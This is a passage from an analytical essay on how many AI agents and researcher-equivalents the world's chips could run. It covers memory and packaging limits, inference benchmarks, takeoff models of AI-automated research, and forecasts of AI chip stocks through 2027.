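This conversion only works if memory is what limits production. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, measured by value, but also over 90% of the capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Bojie Li (2026), in *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, considers packaging the tighter limit, estimating that half the world's packaging capacity would support 40 million chips and half its HBM capacity 80 million. If that ratio held through 2027, Jason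 Li's totals could be too high by up to a factor of two.

Some of the chips will also come into use late, because companies have to build data centres for them. But the projection leaves out chips made before 2025 and designs that don't use HBM, such as Cerebras's.

### From chips to agents

Memory sets an upper limit on the number of agents:

agents per chip = (M − W ÷ n) ÷ (k × L)

M is the memory on each chip, W is the memory the parameters take up, n is the number of chips sharing one set of parameters, k is the cache size per token, and L is the number of tokens each agent keeps in the cache.

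Li's figure for efficient models uses DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 800 gigabytes at 4-bit precision. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 268 gigabytes of usable memory for Nvidia's B300 and 180 for the B200. Although the B300 has only about 50% more memory, a server with eight of them has about 1,340 gigabytes left for caches, the agents' working memory, which is about twice the 640 left on a server with eight B200s.

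Measurements match this closely. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes a test with 384 agent sessions running at once. The B300s' caches held 43 million tokens, or about 112,000 per session, and the B200s' held 22 million, or about 57,000 per session. The test also implies that each token needs at most about 30 kilobytes of cache, a tenth of what Llama-3-70B needs.

The chips must hold the caches in memory and read them fast enough to keep every agent running. Li therefore used benchmarks of real systems serving DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gave about 1.9 billion agents. In the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, Elliot Stewart calls nearly 2 billion the upper bound.

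The leading American developers don't publish the sizes of their best models, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for them. Li probably estimates their hardware needs from the remaining input, the cost of an hour of an agent's work. If an hour of a frontier agent costs 20 times as much as an hour of a DeepSeek agent, it presumably takes up about 20 times as much hardware. Li's range implies that each frontier agent needs between 11 and 58 times as much hardware as a DeepSeek agent, which accounts for the difference between millions and billions. If frontier developers earn higher profit margins than companies serving DeepSeek, estimating hardware from prices makes the hardware figure too high and the frontier count too low.

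The cost of an agent-hour probably also explains much of the gap between 33 and 171 million. Li and Bye calculated that if only 20% of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the two ends of the range differed only in the number of chips, revenue would differ by a factor of 5.2, as the number of agents does. Revenue differs by only a factor of 2, so an agent at the low end must cost at least 2.5 times as much per hour as one at the high end.

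These revenues are well above the trend. Li and Bye expect leading developers' revenue to reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold annually, and they warn of a possible glut of agents. In May 2026, however, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A glut would make it cheaper to assign agents to AI research, while in a shortage every research agent would use capacity that developers could otherwise sell to customers.

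### Speed and pauses

The number of agents a chip can run depends on how fast each agent has to be. The AgentPerf benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, measures how many agents a system can sustain at a set speed. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the target speeds are 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second per agent. Three quarters of requests must reach the target speed, and 95% must start producing an answer within 10, 5 or 3 seconds, respectively.

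SemiAnalysis's AgentX benchmark sets the number of sessions and measures the speed. It replays real Claude Code sessions whose users agreed to share them. According to SemiAnalysis's *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, the recordings omit the prompts and code but keep the length of each request, the pauses and the branching into subagents. Under the counting rules in its *About InferenceX*, a session counts once however many subagents it starts, and it still counts while it is waiting. A chip that runs 48 sessions is therefore generating text for fewer than 48 agents at some moments and for more than 48 at others.

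Agents also read far more than they write, but most of what they read is already in the cache. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) puts the cached share above 95%. METR's RE-Bench runs had 58 input tokens per output token, so at that share the chips would process at most about 3 new input tokens per output token. This reuse depends on sending each request to the chips that already hold the session's cache, and SemiAnalysis warns that it falls sharply if requests are scattered across other chips.

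Caching makes the total number of tokens processed a poor measure of work. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models, recorded 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for people. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already processed.

### From agents to researchers

Li and Bye converted agents into working hours. An agent running nonstop works 4.2 times a full-time week, so the frontier agents would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. This comparison treats an agent's hour as equal to a person's. An agent can write much faster than a person thinks, but it can also spend half its time waiting for a program to finish, or need a day of failed attempts to solve a problem that would take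 a person an hour.

Converting to researcher-equivalents requires both an agent speed and a human token rate. The table below assumes that every agent writes 60 tokens a second, the middle speed in AgentPerf, without pausing. If the agents spent half their time waiting, all the results would halve.

The last column also depends on the number of chips. In SemiAnalysis's test, eight B300s ran 384 sessions, or 48 per chip. If GB300s ran agents at the same density, the 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents would require about 40 million chips. A GB300 has the same 8-bit speed as a GB200, so it counts as about 2.5 H100e, which makes the total 100 million H100e.

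| Human token rate | Tokens per second | Researcher-equivalents | Per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 1.7 | 1.2 to 6.2 billion | 12 to 62 |
| Epoch AI, pace of thought | 8.3 | 240 million to 1.2 billion | 2.4 to 12 |
| Dean | 13.3 | 150 to 770 million | 1.5 to 7.7 |
| METR tasks, fewest tokens | 28 | 71 to 370 million | 0.7 to 3.7 |
| METR tasks, most tokens | 278 | 7 to 37 million | 0.07 to 0.4 |

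The choice of human token rate changes the result by a factor of 167, while the ends of Li's range differ by a factor of about 5.

The estimate of 100 million H100e comes from SemiAnalysis's test rather than Li's forecast, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that global AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 20 million H100e in late 2025 would become nearly 220 million by the end of 2027, and the ratios in the last column would be less than half as large.

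Before any adjustment for speed, the estimate for 100 million H100e works out to 0.33 to 1.7 frontier agents per H100e. At 60 tokens a second each, these agents would produce 20 to 103 tokens a second per H100e. Epoch AI's earlier figures imply about 55 for very long texts, so the assumed speed is at least plausible.

Only a small part of this workforce would do AI research at any one company. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If one developer had a tenth of the chips in Li's estimate and used 6% of them to run AI researchers, the share Dean assumed, it could run about 200,000 to 1 million agents, compared with Dean's 300,000 to 600,000 copies during 2027. Li's total is hundreds of times larger than Dean's mainly because Li counted everyone's chips and assumed they would all run agents.

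### Rating chips for inference

H100e can be a misleading unit for inference. The GB200 and GB300 both count as about 2.5 H100e, but SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.83 times as much throughput from the GB300 as from the GB200 when running DeepSeek V4 Pro with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request. SemiAnalysis attributed the difference to the GB300's extra memory. The GB300 is also about 1.5 times as fast at 4-bit arithmetic, which the test used and H100e ignores, but that alone can't explain the whole difference.

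The advantage varies with the workload and the unit of comparison. In SemiAnalysis's agent test, the B300 and B200 performed about equally well for their total cost, though the B300 could deliver some extra throughput. That difference might matter little to a buyer choosing between them, but it matters more when estimating how many agents a given number of H100e can run, because that calculation doesn't include the cost of the chips.

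*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Dean had already replaced H100e with a bandwidth measure, but bandwidth alone leaves out memory capacity and communication between chips.

Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, used the new index to compare the 4.6-fold growth in inference capacity with the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit computing power. The average H100e therefore became about 1.8 times as good at running agents (4.6 / 2.6). Two such years would roughly triple the number of agents each H100e can run, even if the models did not improve.

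Nvidia reports a much larger gap between its own chips. On AgentPerf's 180-token tier, a GB300 rack ran up to 20 times as many DeepSeek agents per megawatt as the older H200. If a GB300 draws 1.5 times as much power as an H200, counting each chip's share of its server's power, that is 30 times as many agents per chip and 12 times as many per H100e. Nvidia chose a comparison that favours its new product, and the gap is probably smaller at 20 tokens a second because older chips can sustain that speed more easily.

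### Counts from GPUs and electricity

Bojie Li's March 2026 estimates concern hardware that already existed. In the first, the world has 6 million H200-equivalents and uses 60% of them for inference. An eight-chip server produces 3,000 tokens a second at its peak, but operators keep half of that capacity spare for busy periods. At 100 tokens a second per agent, each server runs 15 "digital employees", and the servers together run 6.8 million. This is 1.9 per H100e used for inference, slightly above the top of the range derived from Jason Li's estimate.

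The second calculation divides the 10 gigawatts of electricity available for inference by 650 watts per digital employee, which gives 15.4 million employees. It is only a partial check on the first. With 15 employees on eight chips, 650 watts per employee is about 1.2 kilowatts per chip, so the electricity could power 8.2 million chips instead of 3.6 million. Both calculations therefore appear to use the same throughput per chip, and an error in that figure would affect both.

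Bojie Li also divided the AI industry's annual revenue of about $90 billion by the price of a digital employee's output. At $15 per million tokens, the revenue would pay for 8.7 million employees, each working 160 hours a month. The 6.8 million employees that the chips could support work around the clock, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. At 40 hours a week, the chips could support 28 million, more than three times as many as the revenue would pay for.

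The number of chips may be too low. Epoch AI counted roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025, and if each matched an H200, Bojie Li's method would give 22 million agents. But the throughput may be too high, because Bojie Li assumed that reading input takes almost no compute. Even with 95% of the input cached, the chips would have to process three new input tokens for every token the RE-Bench agents wrote.

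Bojie Li expected each digital employee to do as much coding and writing as 10 to 100 people who don't use AI. At 100 tokens a second, an agent writes about 12 times as fast as Epoch AI's pace of human thought, which is consistent with the low end of that range. For speed alone to make an agent worth 100 people, humans would have to think at 60 tokens a minute, a rate even lower than Aschenbrenner's. Li expected no advantage on desktop software, because agents take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people do.

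## How takeoff models turn chips into research labour

A takeoff model is a mathematical model of how fast AI progress speeds up once AI does AI research. It needs a rule for how much progress given amounts of research labour and experiment compute produce together. The number of AI researchers a company can run isn't enough, because researchers test their ideas by running experiments on chips, and 100 million of them with no chips for experiments would learn very little.

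Modellers usually borrow the rule for combining labour and compute from economics. In a Cobb-Douglas function, progress is proportional to a power of labour multiplied by a power of compute, so enough of either input can make up for a shortage of the other. In a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function, a parameter called ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is below zero, adding labour to a fixed amount of compute eventually stops helping.

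### Davidson's trillions of AGIs

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures hardware in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as more chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes the net effect of better algorithms in the same way.

Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run. The training compute would therefore be enough to run one AGI for 10²⁰ seconds. A cluster that finished the training in about four months (10⁷ seconds) could run 10 trillion AGIs at once, which matches Davidson's total.

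Stewart Hunter and Taylor summarised Davidson's figures as a range from 30 million to 3 trillion AGIs. The low end is how many copies of a hypothetical GPT-6 could run on the cluster that trained it. The high end comes from a passage in which the world's chips perform 10³⁷ effective FLOP in a year and a tenth of that runs AGIs doing software research. One AGI uses about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so that tenth, 10³⁶ FLOP, could run about 3 trillion of them.

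The two ends of the range differ by a factor of 100,000, mostly because of training. Davidson's AGI takes about 3 million times as much compute to train as the hypothetical GPT-6 but only 10 times as much to run, so a developer with enough compute to train it could run an enormous number of copies. Davidson took the training requirement from Cotra's biological anchors report, which allowed for so much training compute because a model might have to think for months to produce a single data point. If AGI needs much less compute to train, the number of copies falls far below the trillions. At 10²⁸ FLOP, a cluster that could finish the training in four months could run only 100,000 AGIs. Davidson warned that if training took less than about 10²⁸ FLOP, there might be too few AGIs to speed up research much.

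Converting these figures to chips requires an assumption about how much algorithms improve after 2020. An H100e doing 400 trillion useful operations a second could run 0.04 of an AGI with 2020 algorithms. Davidson assumed that, without help from AI, algorithmic efficiency would double every 2.5 years, and called this conservative. Genewein and colleagues use a threefold gain every year. The table applies both rates, assuming that gains in training efficiency carry over fully to running the model.

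| Algorithms | Gain since 2020 | AGIs per H100e | H100e needed for 3 trillion AGIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 0.04 | 75 trillion |
| 2030, doubling every 2.5 years | 16 | 0.6 | 4.7 trillion |
| 2043, doubling every 2.5 years | 590 | 24 | 130 billion |
| 2030, tripling every year | 59,000 | 2,400 | 1.3 billion |

Davidson's simulations gave 2043 as the median date for full automation of cognitive work. The ratio for that year, 24 per H100e, is close to Aschenbrenner's 17.6 and Dean's 12.9. The trillions in that row come from assuming about 6,500 times as many chips as the world had in late 2025, not from an unusually efficient AGI. The agreement between the three ratios means little, because the last row assumes a different rate of software progress and gets a ratio a hundred times higher, 13 years earlier.

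### From a headcount to an amount of research

Davidson's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three CES functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines labour, capital and effective compute. Davidson divides the work into many small tasks and assumes that AI takes over a growing fraction f of them. The model does not calculate the rate of progress directly from the number of AGIs.

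Automation then helps in two ways. People move to the tasks that remain, so each of those gets 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as much human labour. The AIs can also do far more of the automated tasks than people ever did, although the value of this depends on how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. With unlimited AI labour,

largest gain in output = 1 ÷ (1 − f)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. If AI does half the tasks, output at least doubles, but it rises at most 8-fold even with trillions of AGIs.

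When AI can do every cognitive task, the number of people no longer limits progress, but the amount of equipment still does. Davidson guessed that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold, though he called the guess wild. In software research, the limiting equipment is the chips that run experiments. Davidson also assumed that at most about 20% of the world's compute could run AIs doing software research.

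His full *Takeoff speeds report* proposes a unit that allows for all this, the "remote human worker equivalent". If people and AIs together make as much progress in a month as 1,000 remote workers would have made without AI, their output is 1,000 equivalents. A researcher-equivalent, by contrast, depends only on how much AI activity matches one person. If people still had to do a tenth of the tasks, a company could run a billion researcher-equivalents and make far less progress than a billion workers would.

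### GATE

Like Davidson's model, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, links automation to effective compute and estimates the training requirement for AGI partly from the brain. Its inputs to research are the fraction of tasks AI has automated, the compute that runs the automated work and the compute that runs experiments. With its median settings, full AGI arrives in 2034.

GATE's main addition is investment. In the model, automation raises economic output, which pays for more chips, though expanding chip production quickly adds costs. Users can change the returns to research, the compute required for full automation and how strongly AI work depends on human work. GATE is therefore better suited to forecasting how many chips the world will build than to estimating how many researchers each chip can run.

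In a review for Epoch AI, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought the GATE model handled the path from AI revenue to new chip factories better than earlier models. He found it unclear how GATE accounted for falling returns to software research, or for AIs becoming better researchers when trained with more compute. Those two factors matter more than the path to new factories when estimating the number of AI researchers.

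### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project explained its December 2025 model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The amount of coding labour on each task is

coding labour = human coders + η × compute running AI coders

The parameter η is the number of human coders that one unit of compute replaces, so it is a version of researcher-equivalents per H100e. For each task, η is zero until models can do it, then takes an initial value and rises as a power of effective compute. A fixed number of chips therefore supplies more labour as models improve, an effect that the counts of copies in earlier estimates left out.

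The project doesn't give a headcount for its milestone of full coding automation. It defines an Automated Coder as an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, which implies at least as many coder-equivalents as the company had coders. At Dean's ratio of 12.9 per H100e, replacing 1,000 people would take only 78 chips. A company with hundreds of thousands of chips for this work would have far more coding labour than before, and the model's remaining equations determine the value of the extra labour.

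The tasks combine through a CES function with ρ = −2, so they substitute for each other less easily than in Davidson's model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) allows no substitution between tasks and assumes that people, who work more slowly than AIs, always limit progress. Its calculation therefore does not depend on the number of AI copies. The next table shows the most that unlimited AI labour could multiply the output of a fixed human staff under each assumption.

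| Share of tasks automated | METR, no substitution | AI Futures, ρ = −2 | Davidson, ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million |

The AI Futures figures cover only coding, and all three columns leave out limits on experiments. Even so, whether AI can do the last 10% of tasks matters more than any plausible error in the number of copies. Until it can, a company with 100 million AI researchers may progress hardly any faster than one with 5 million.

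After adding up coding labour, the AI Futures Model reduces it for the difficulty of working in parallel and combines it with experiment compute:

experiment throughput = (α × C^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α) × L^(0.5ρ))^(1/ρ)

L is coding labour, C is experiment compute, and α sets their relative weight. The exponents of 0.5 and 0.65 mean that doubling labour counts as a 41% increase and doubling compute as a 57% increase. The median estimate for ρ is −0.155, close enough to zero that labour can make up for scarce compute over a wide range, but not indefinitely. The 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is 2-fold to 201-fold.

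That interval is enough to test how much a given headcount would raise throughput. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 human coders, and its labour, compute and throughput are all set to 1. The table shows the speed-up if it replaces the coders with AI labour equal to Dean's 5.2 million researchers or Aschenbrenner's 100 million, while experiment compute stays the same. The middle row uses 20, roughly the geometric midpoint of the interval.

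| Speed-up from unlimited coders | From 5.2 million | From 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 201 | 7.7 | 13 |

Aschenbrenner's workforce is 19 times as large as Dean's, but it produces at most 1.7 times as much experimental work. If the AI Futures Model is roughly right, most of the difference between the estimated numbers of researchers has little effect on the speed of progress just after coding is automated.

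Research taste has a more direct effect, because the model multiplies throughput by it. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile of taste gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. An AI that matched that researcher would speed up progress as much as a very large increase in the number of coders. The authors therefore expect a rapid takeoff, if one happens, to come mainly from better taste.

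The 2026 revisions mostly concern dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update lists reasons such as faster progress on METR's tasks and a lower estimate of the skill required, but it does not list a change to the conversion from compute to labour. An earlier date does mean that fewer chips are available. If global computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate Emberson measured, there would be about a sixth as much of it 18 months earlier.

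### What 100 million parallel researchers are worth

The exponent of 0.5 on labour is a common way to represent the cost of working in parallel. If N researchers work at the same time,

effective labour = N^λ

Doubling the number of researchers doubles their output if λ = 1, but adds less if λ is lower, because researchers partly repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. Davidson ranked this penalty third among the parameters that most affected his forecasts of takeoff speed, after the compute needed for AGI and the gap between AGI and weaker systems.

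The AI Futures Project sets λ at about 0.5. In a July 2026 note on Anthropic, METR (2026) guessed that making researchers 3.5 times as productive would double the overall pace of research, which implies an exponent of about 0.55. This exponent is a rough substitute for λ, because it includes the limit set by compute and measures the effect of making researchers more productive rather than adding more of them.

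| Exponent | Effective labour of 1,000 researchers | Effective labour of 100 million | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 1,000 | 100 million | 100,000-fold |
| 0.55 (from METR's guess) | 45 | 25,000 | 560-fold |
| 0.5 (AI Futures) | 32 | 10,000 | 320-fold |

The unit of effective labour is one researcher working alone. With λ = 0.5, 100 million researchers do 10,000 times as much as a single person. That is 100 times as much as a team of 10,000, which has an effective labour of only 100.

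If the penalty applies to the number of copies but not to their speed, making copies faster adds more effective labour than running proportionally more of them. With λ at 0.5, Dean's first-quarter workforce of 300,000 copies at 17 times human speed has an effective labour of about 9,300, compared with 2,300 for 5.2 million copies at human speed. This fourfold advantage assumes that the faster copies don't spend the time they save waiting for experiments.

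This makes it easier to justify giving up copies for speed. Under Steinhardt's rule, replacing k³ copies with one that runs k² times faster multiplies effective labour by k^(2 − 3λ), which is an increase if λ is below two thirds. At λ = 0.5 and k = 5, the company loses four fifths of its total tokens but gets 2.2 times as much effective labour. Aschenbrenner's smaller, faster workforce could therefore be more productive despite having fewer researcher-equivalents.

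### A ceiling on parallel work

If λ is constant, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

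Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, proposes that useful research input is limited by whichever is scarcer: the researchers and other resources available, or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide up their work and combine the results. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents is one example. Suppose a company runs 100 million AI researchers, but its tools can keep only 1 million usefully occupied. The other 99 million would add nothing until the tools improved, whereas with λ = 0.5 they would raise output tenfold.

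Part of the limit comes from experiments, because some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run shorter. The rest comes from coordination, because a million researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating each other's plans. AI copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time improvement when AI researchers replace human ones. But copies of one model also share its biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr.

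The outcome then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research labour grows, the usual models are right. If it improves more slowly than labour grows but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but the acceleration comes later. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise growth to a faster steady rate without causing an explosion.

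Trammell gives no estimate of the ceiling and says that hardly anyone has studied it. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period and recording when extra agents start to duplicate work. Until somebody does this, the figure of 100 million researchers is a count of potential labour, and the usable part could be much smaller.

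### Whether AI researchers are worth their chips

In all these models, a company can run AI researchers and experiments at the same time, but both need chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that early AI researchers might not be worth the chips they use, and that the sensible number of copies to run is zero if their ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers.

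The argument starts from the claim that AI companies are short of experiment chips rather than people. Sholto Douglas, then a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, guessed that the Gemini programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute. Researchers already have long lists of untested ideas. If a company had idle experiment chips, it would hire more people to use them, because salaries are small compared with the cost of a cluster. A well-run company should therefore always be short of chips.

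Inference Magazine also rejects the assumption that a company can turn its whole training cluster over to AI researchers, because the company would then have nowhere to train its next model. It makes a very rough guess that a company uses 60% of its chips for customers, 30% for training and 10% for experiments. Chips for AI researchers would have to come from the share used for experiments. Nobody would test the AI researchers' ideas if they were only 90% as good as the best human ideas, but the company should start switching to AI researchers if their ideas were 105% as good.

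Taking chips from experiments to run AI researchers matters little for a few thousand researchers, but a lot for as many as the chips allow. Suppose a company has 1 million H100e, including 100,000 for experiments, and one H100e runs 1.6 researchers, the lowest round-the-clock figure from METR's tasks. A thousand AI researchers would take 625 chips from experiments. By Douglas's guess, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.7, that would slow progress by 0.4%, and almost any help with coding or checking results would make up for it. But 100,000 researchers would take 62,500 chips and cut progress by half, so they would have to be very useful to make up for the loss.

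Aschenbrenner had anticipated the objection in 2024. He expected AI researchers to know the whole machine-learning literature and every experiment the company had run, and to spend the equivalent of centuries choosing and debugging an experiment. He also thought they could test ideas on small models first. For these reasons, he claimed they would use experiment chips at least ten times as effectively as people. With Douglas's exponent, giving up half the chips and using the rest ten times as well would make progress about three times as fast. If the AI researchers used the remaining chips only twice as well as people, the speed of progress would not change.

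Inference Magazine considers it unfounded to assume that the first AI researchers will be that skilled, and suspects that the best people may already choose experiments about as well as anyone can. But it accepts that AI researchers with superhuman intuition about which experiments will work could greatly increase output without more chips. The two sides therefore disagree about how soon AI will have better judgement, though they agree that such judgement would justify the chips.

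Dean's 6% research share reflects the same concern about a shortage of experiment chips. The shares differ so much because they depend on the choice of model. If 1% more labour raises progress by a% and 1% more experiment compute raises it by b%, the best fraction of research chips to give to AI researchers is a ÷ (a + b).

In a Cobb-Douglas model, a and b are constant. METR guesses that a, for labour, is 0.55, and Douglas guesses that b, for compute, is 0.7, so AI researchers should get 44% of the chips, close to Aschenbrenner's half. In the AI Futures Model, a falls as labour becomes plentiful. With 100 million researchers and the middle assumption in the table above, a is about 0.1 and b is about 0.52, so the best fraction is 16%. Dean allocates 6% of all chips to AI researchers at the end of 2027, which is 15% of the chips used for researchers and experiments together. The match is partly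 luck, but it shows that Aschenbrenner and Dean could both be allocating chips sensibly while disagreeing about how well labour replaces experiments.

The same exponents affect whether progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research had produced about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so progress accelerates if this value is above 1. But if experiment compute stays fixed and accounts for a share p of research input in a Cobb-Douglas model, the value falls to 1.25 × (1 − p). Progress then stops accelerating once p exceeds 20%, and Douglas's guess would put p well above that. Davidson still thought an explosion in software progress more likely than not, but he listed experiments that need a lot of compute among the things that could prevent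 it.

In its strongest form, Inference Magazine's argument is that AI that codes well but has worse ideas than people would add little to research output. Evidence from AI companies goes against this. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI caused most of a roughly twofold speed-up. Companies also pay for large numbers of agents, as the $23,000 daily bills show, even though the agents' judgement is still worse than that of their best researchers, so they presumably consider the labour worth the chips.

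Compute still appears to limit progress. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had sped up research overall by a factor of well under two, and METR pointed out that researchers themselves could still have become more than twice as productive. Without limits from compute or crowding, the pace of research would have risen as much as their productivity.

Aschenbrenner's claim of a tenfold improvement in the use of experiments has less support so far. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used some of their chip-hours to rerun nearly identical experiments. A careful human researcher would have got more from the same chips. Aschenbrenner's claim is about models that can do a researcher's whole job, which these can't yet do, but the result suggests that a model may be able to run experiments before it can choose them well.

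## Chips forecast and chips counted

Aschenbrenner and Dean both had to forecast how many chips would exist in 2027. Analysts have since counted the chips sold through 2025 and estimated how many each leading company uses. So far, both forecasts look roughly right.

### The world's stock

In April 2025, Dean estimated the world's stock at 10 million H100e and expected it to reach 18 million by the end of that year, 40 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. The forecast combined a 1.35-fold annual gain in performance per unit of chip area with 1.65-fold annual growth in the area produced. Dean expected packaging and fast memory, rather than processor factories, to limit production.

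Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the first count, a total of more than 15 million H100e, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates to 8 January 2026. This total seemed to fall short of the forecast, but it probably left out the last months of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published in May, puts cumulative sales at about 16 million H100e by the end of September 2025 and 20 million by the end of December.

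Chips also take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were. Dean's 18 million lies between the number sold and the number running.

Dean overestimated the stock at the end of 2024 and then underestimated its growth. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies about 6.7 million at the end of 2024, compared with Dean's 8.5 million. Part of the error probably came from Google's chips. Dean assumed that Nvidia produced 1.2 million H100e in 2023 and that other companies, mostly Google, produced 800,000. The sales table in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* adds up to about 1.1 million for Nvidia that year, but only 190,000 for Google.

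The latest figures for 2026 are growth rates rather than totals. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Voronoi's *Ranked* reports that Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total, so the total was about 4.5 million. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, cumulative sales will reach about 53 million H100e at the end of 2026 and 136 million at the end of 2027. The table compares these projections with Dean's forecast, assuming installation takes one quarter.

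| End of year | Forecast (H100e) | Sold | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | 16 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 53 million (projected) | 42 million (projected) |
| 2027 | 100 million | 136 million (projected) | 108 million (projected) |

The forecast of 100 million requires little growth in quarterly sales after 2026. If they stopped rising at the end of that year, cumulative sales would still reach about 98 million a year later. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Emberson's faster rate of 3.3-fold a year is an average since 2022, so it includes the surge of 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold.

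### The leading company's stock

Dean assumed for illustration that OpenAI would be the leading company, with an average of 1 million H100e in 2025 and 4 million in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate during 2025, it averaged about 900,000, which is 10% below Dean's forecast.

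For 2026, Epoch AI expects OpenAI's computing power to roughly quadruple again. That would mean about 7 million H100e at the end of the year and an average of 3.8 million over the year, compared with Dean's 4 million. OpenAI's planned spending provides a rough check. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At $1.50 to $2 per H100e-hour, within the range of prices Epoch AI used for 2024 and 2025, that would pay for 2.9 to 3.8 million H100e running all year. Rental prices have risen in 2026, so 2.9 million may be the closer estimate.

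Several companies had fleets of similar size, which makes Dean's choice of leader less important. The next table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100e (median) | 90% interval | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 2.0 |
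| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 1.3 |

Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold at OpenAI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the same hourly prices, that would pay for 2.3 to 3 million H100e. Part of the money goes to SpaceX, which rents Anthropic an entire data centre of about 280,000 H100e.

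The leading AI companies can't increase their computing power faster than the rest of the industry for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's running chips at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. From then on, a company could add chips only about as fast as the industry made them.

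### From gigawatts to chips

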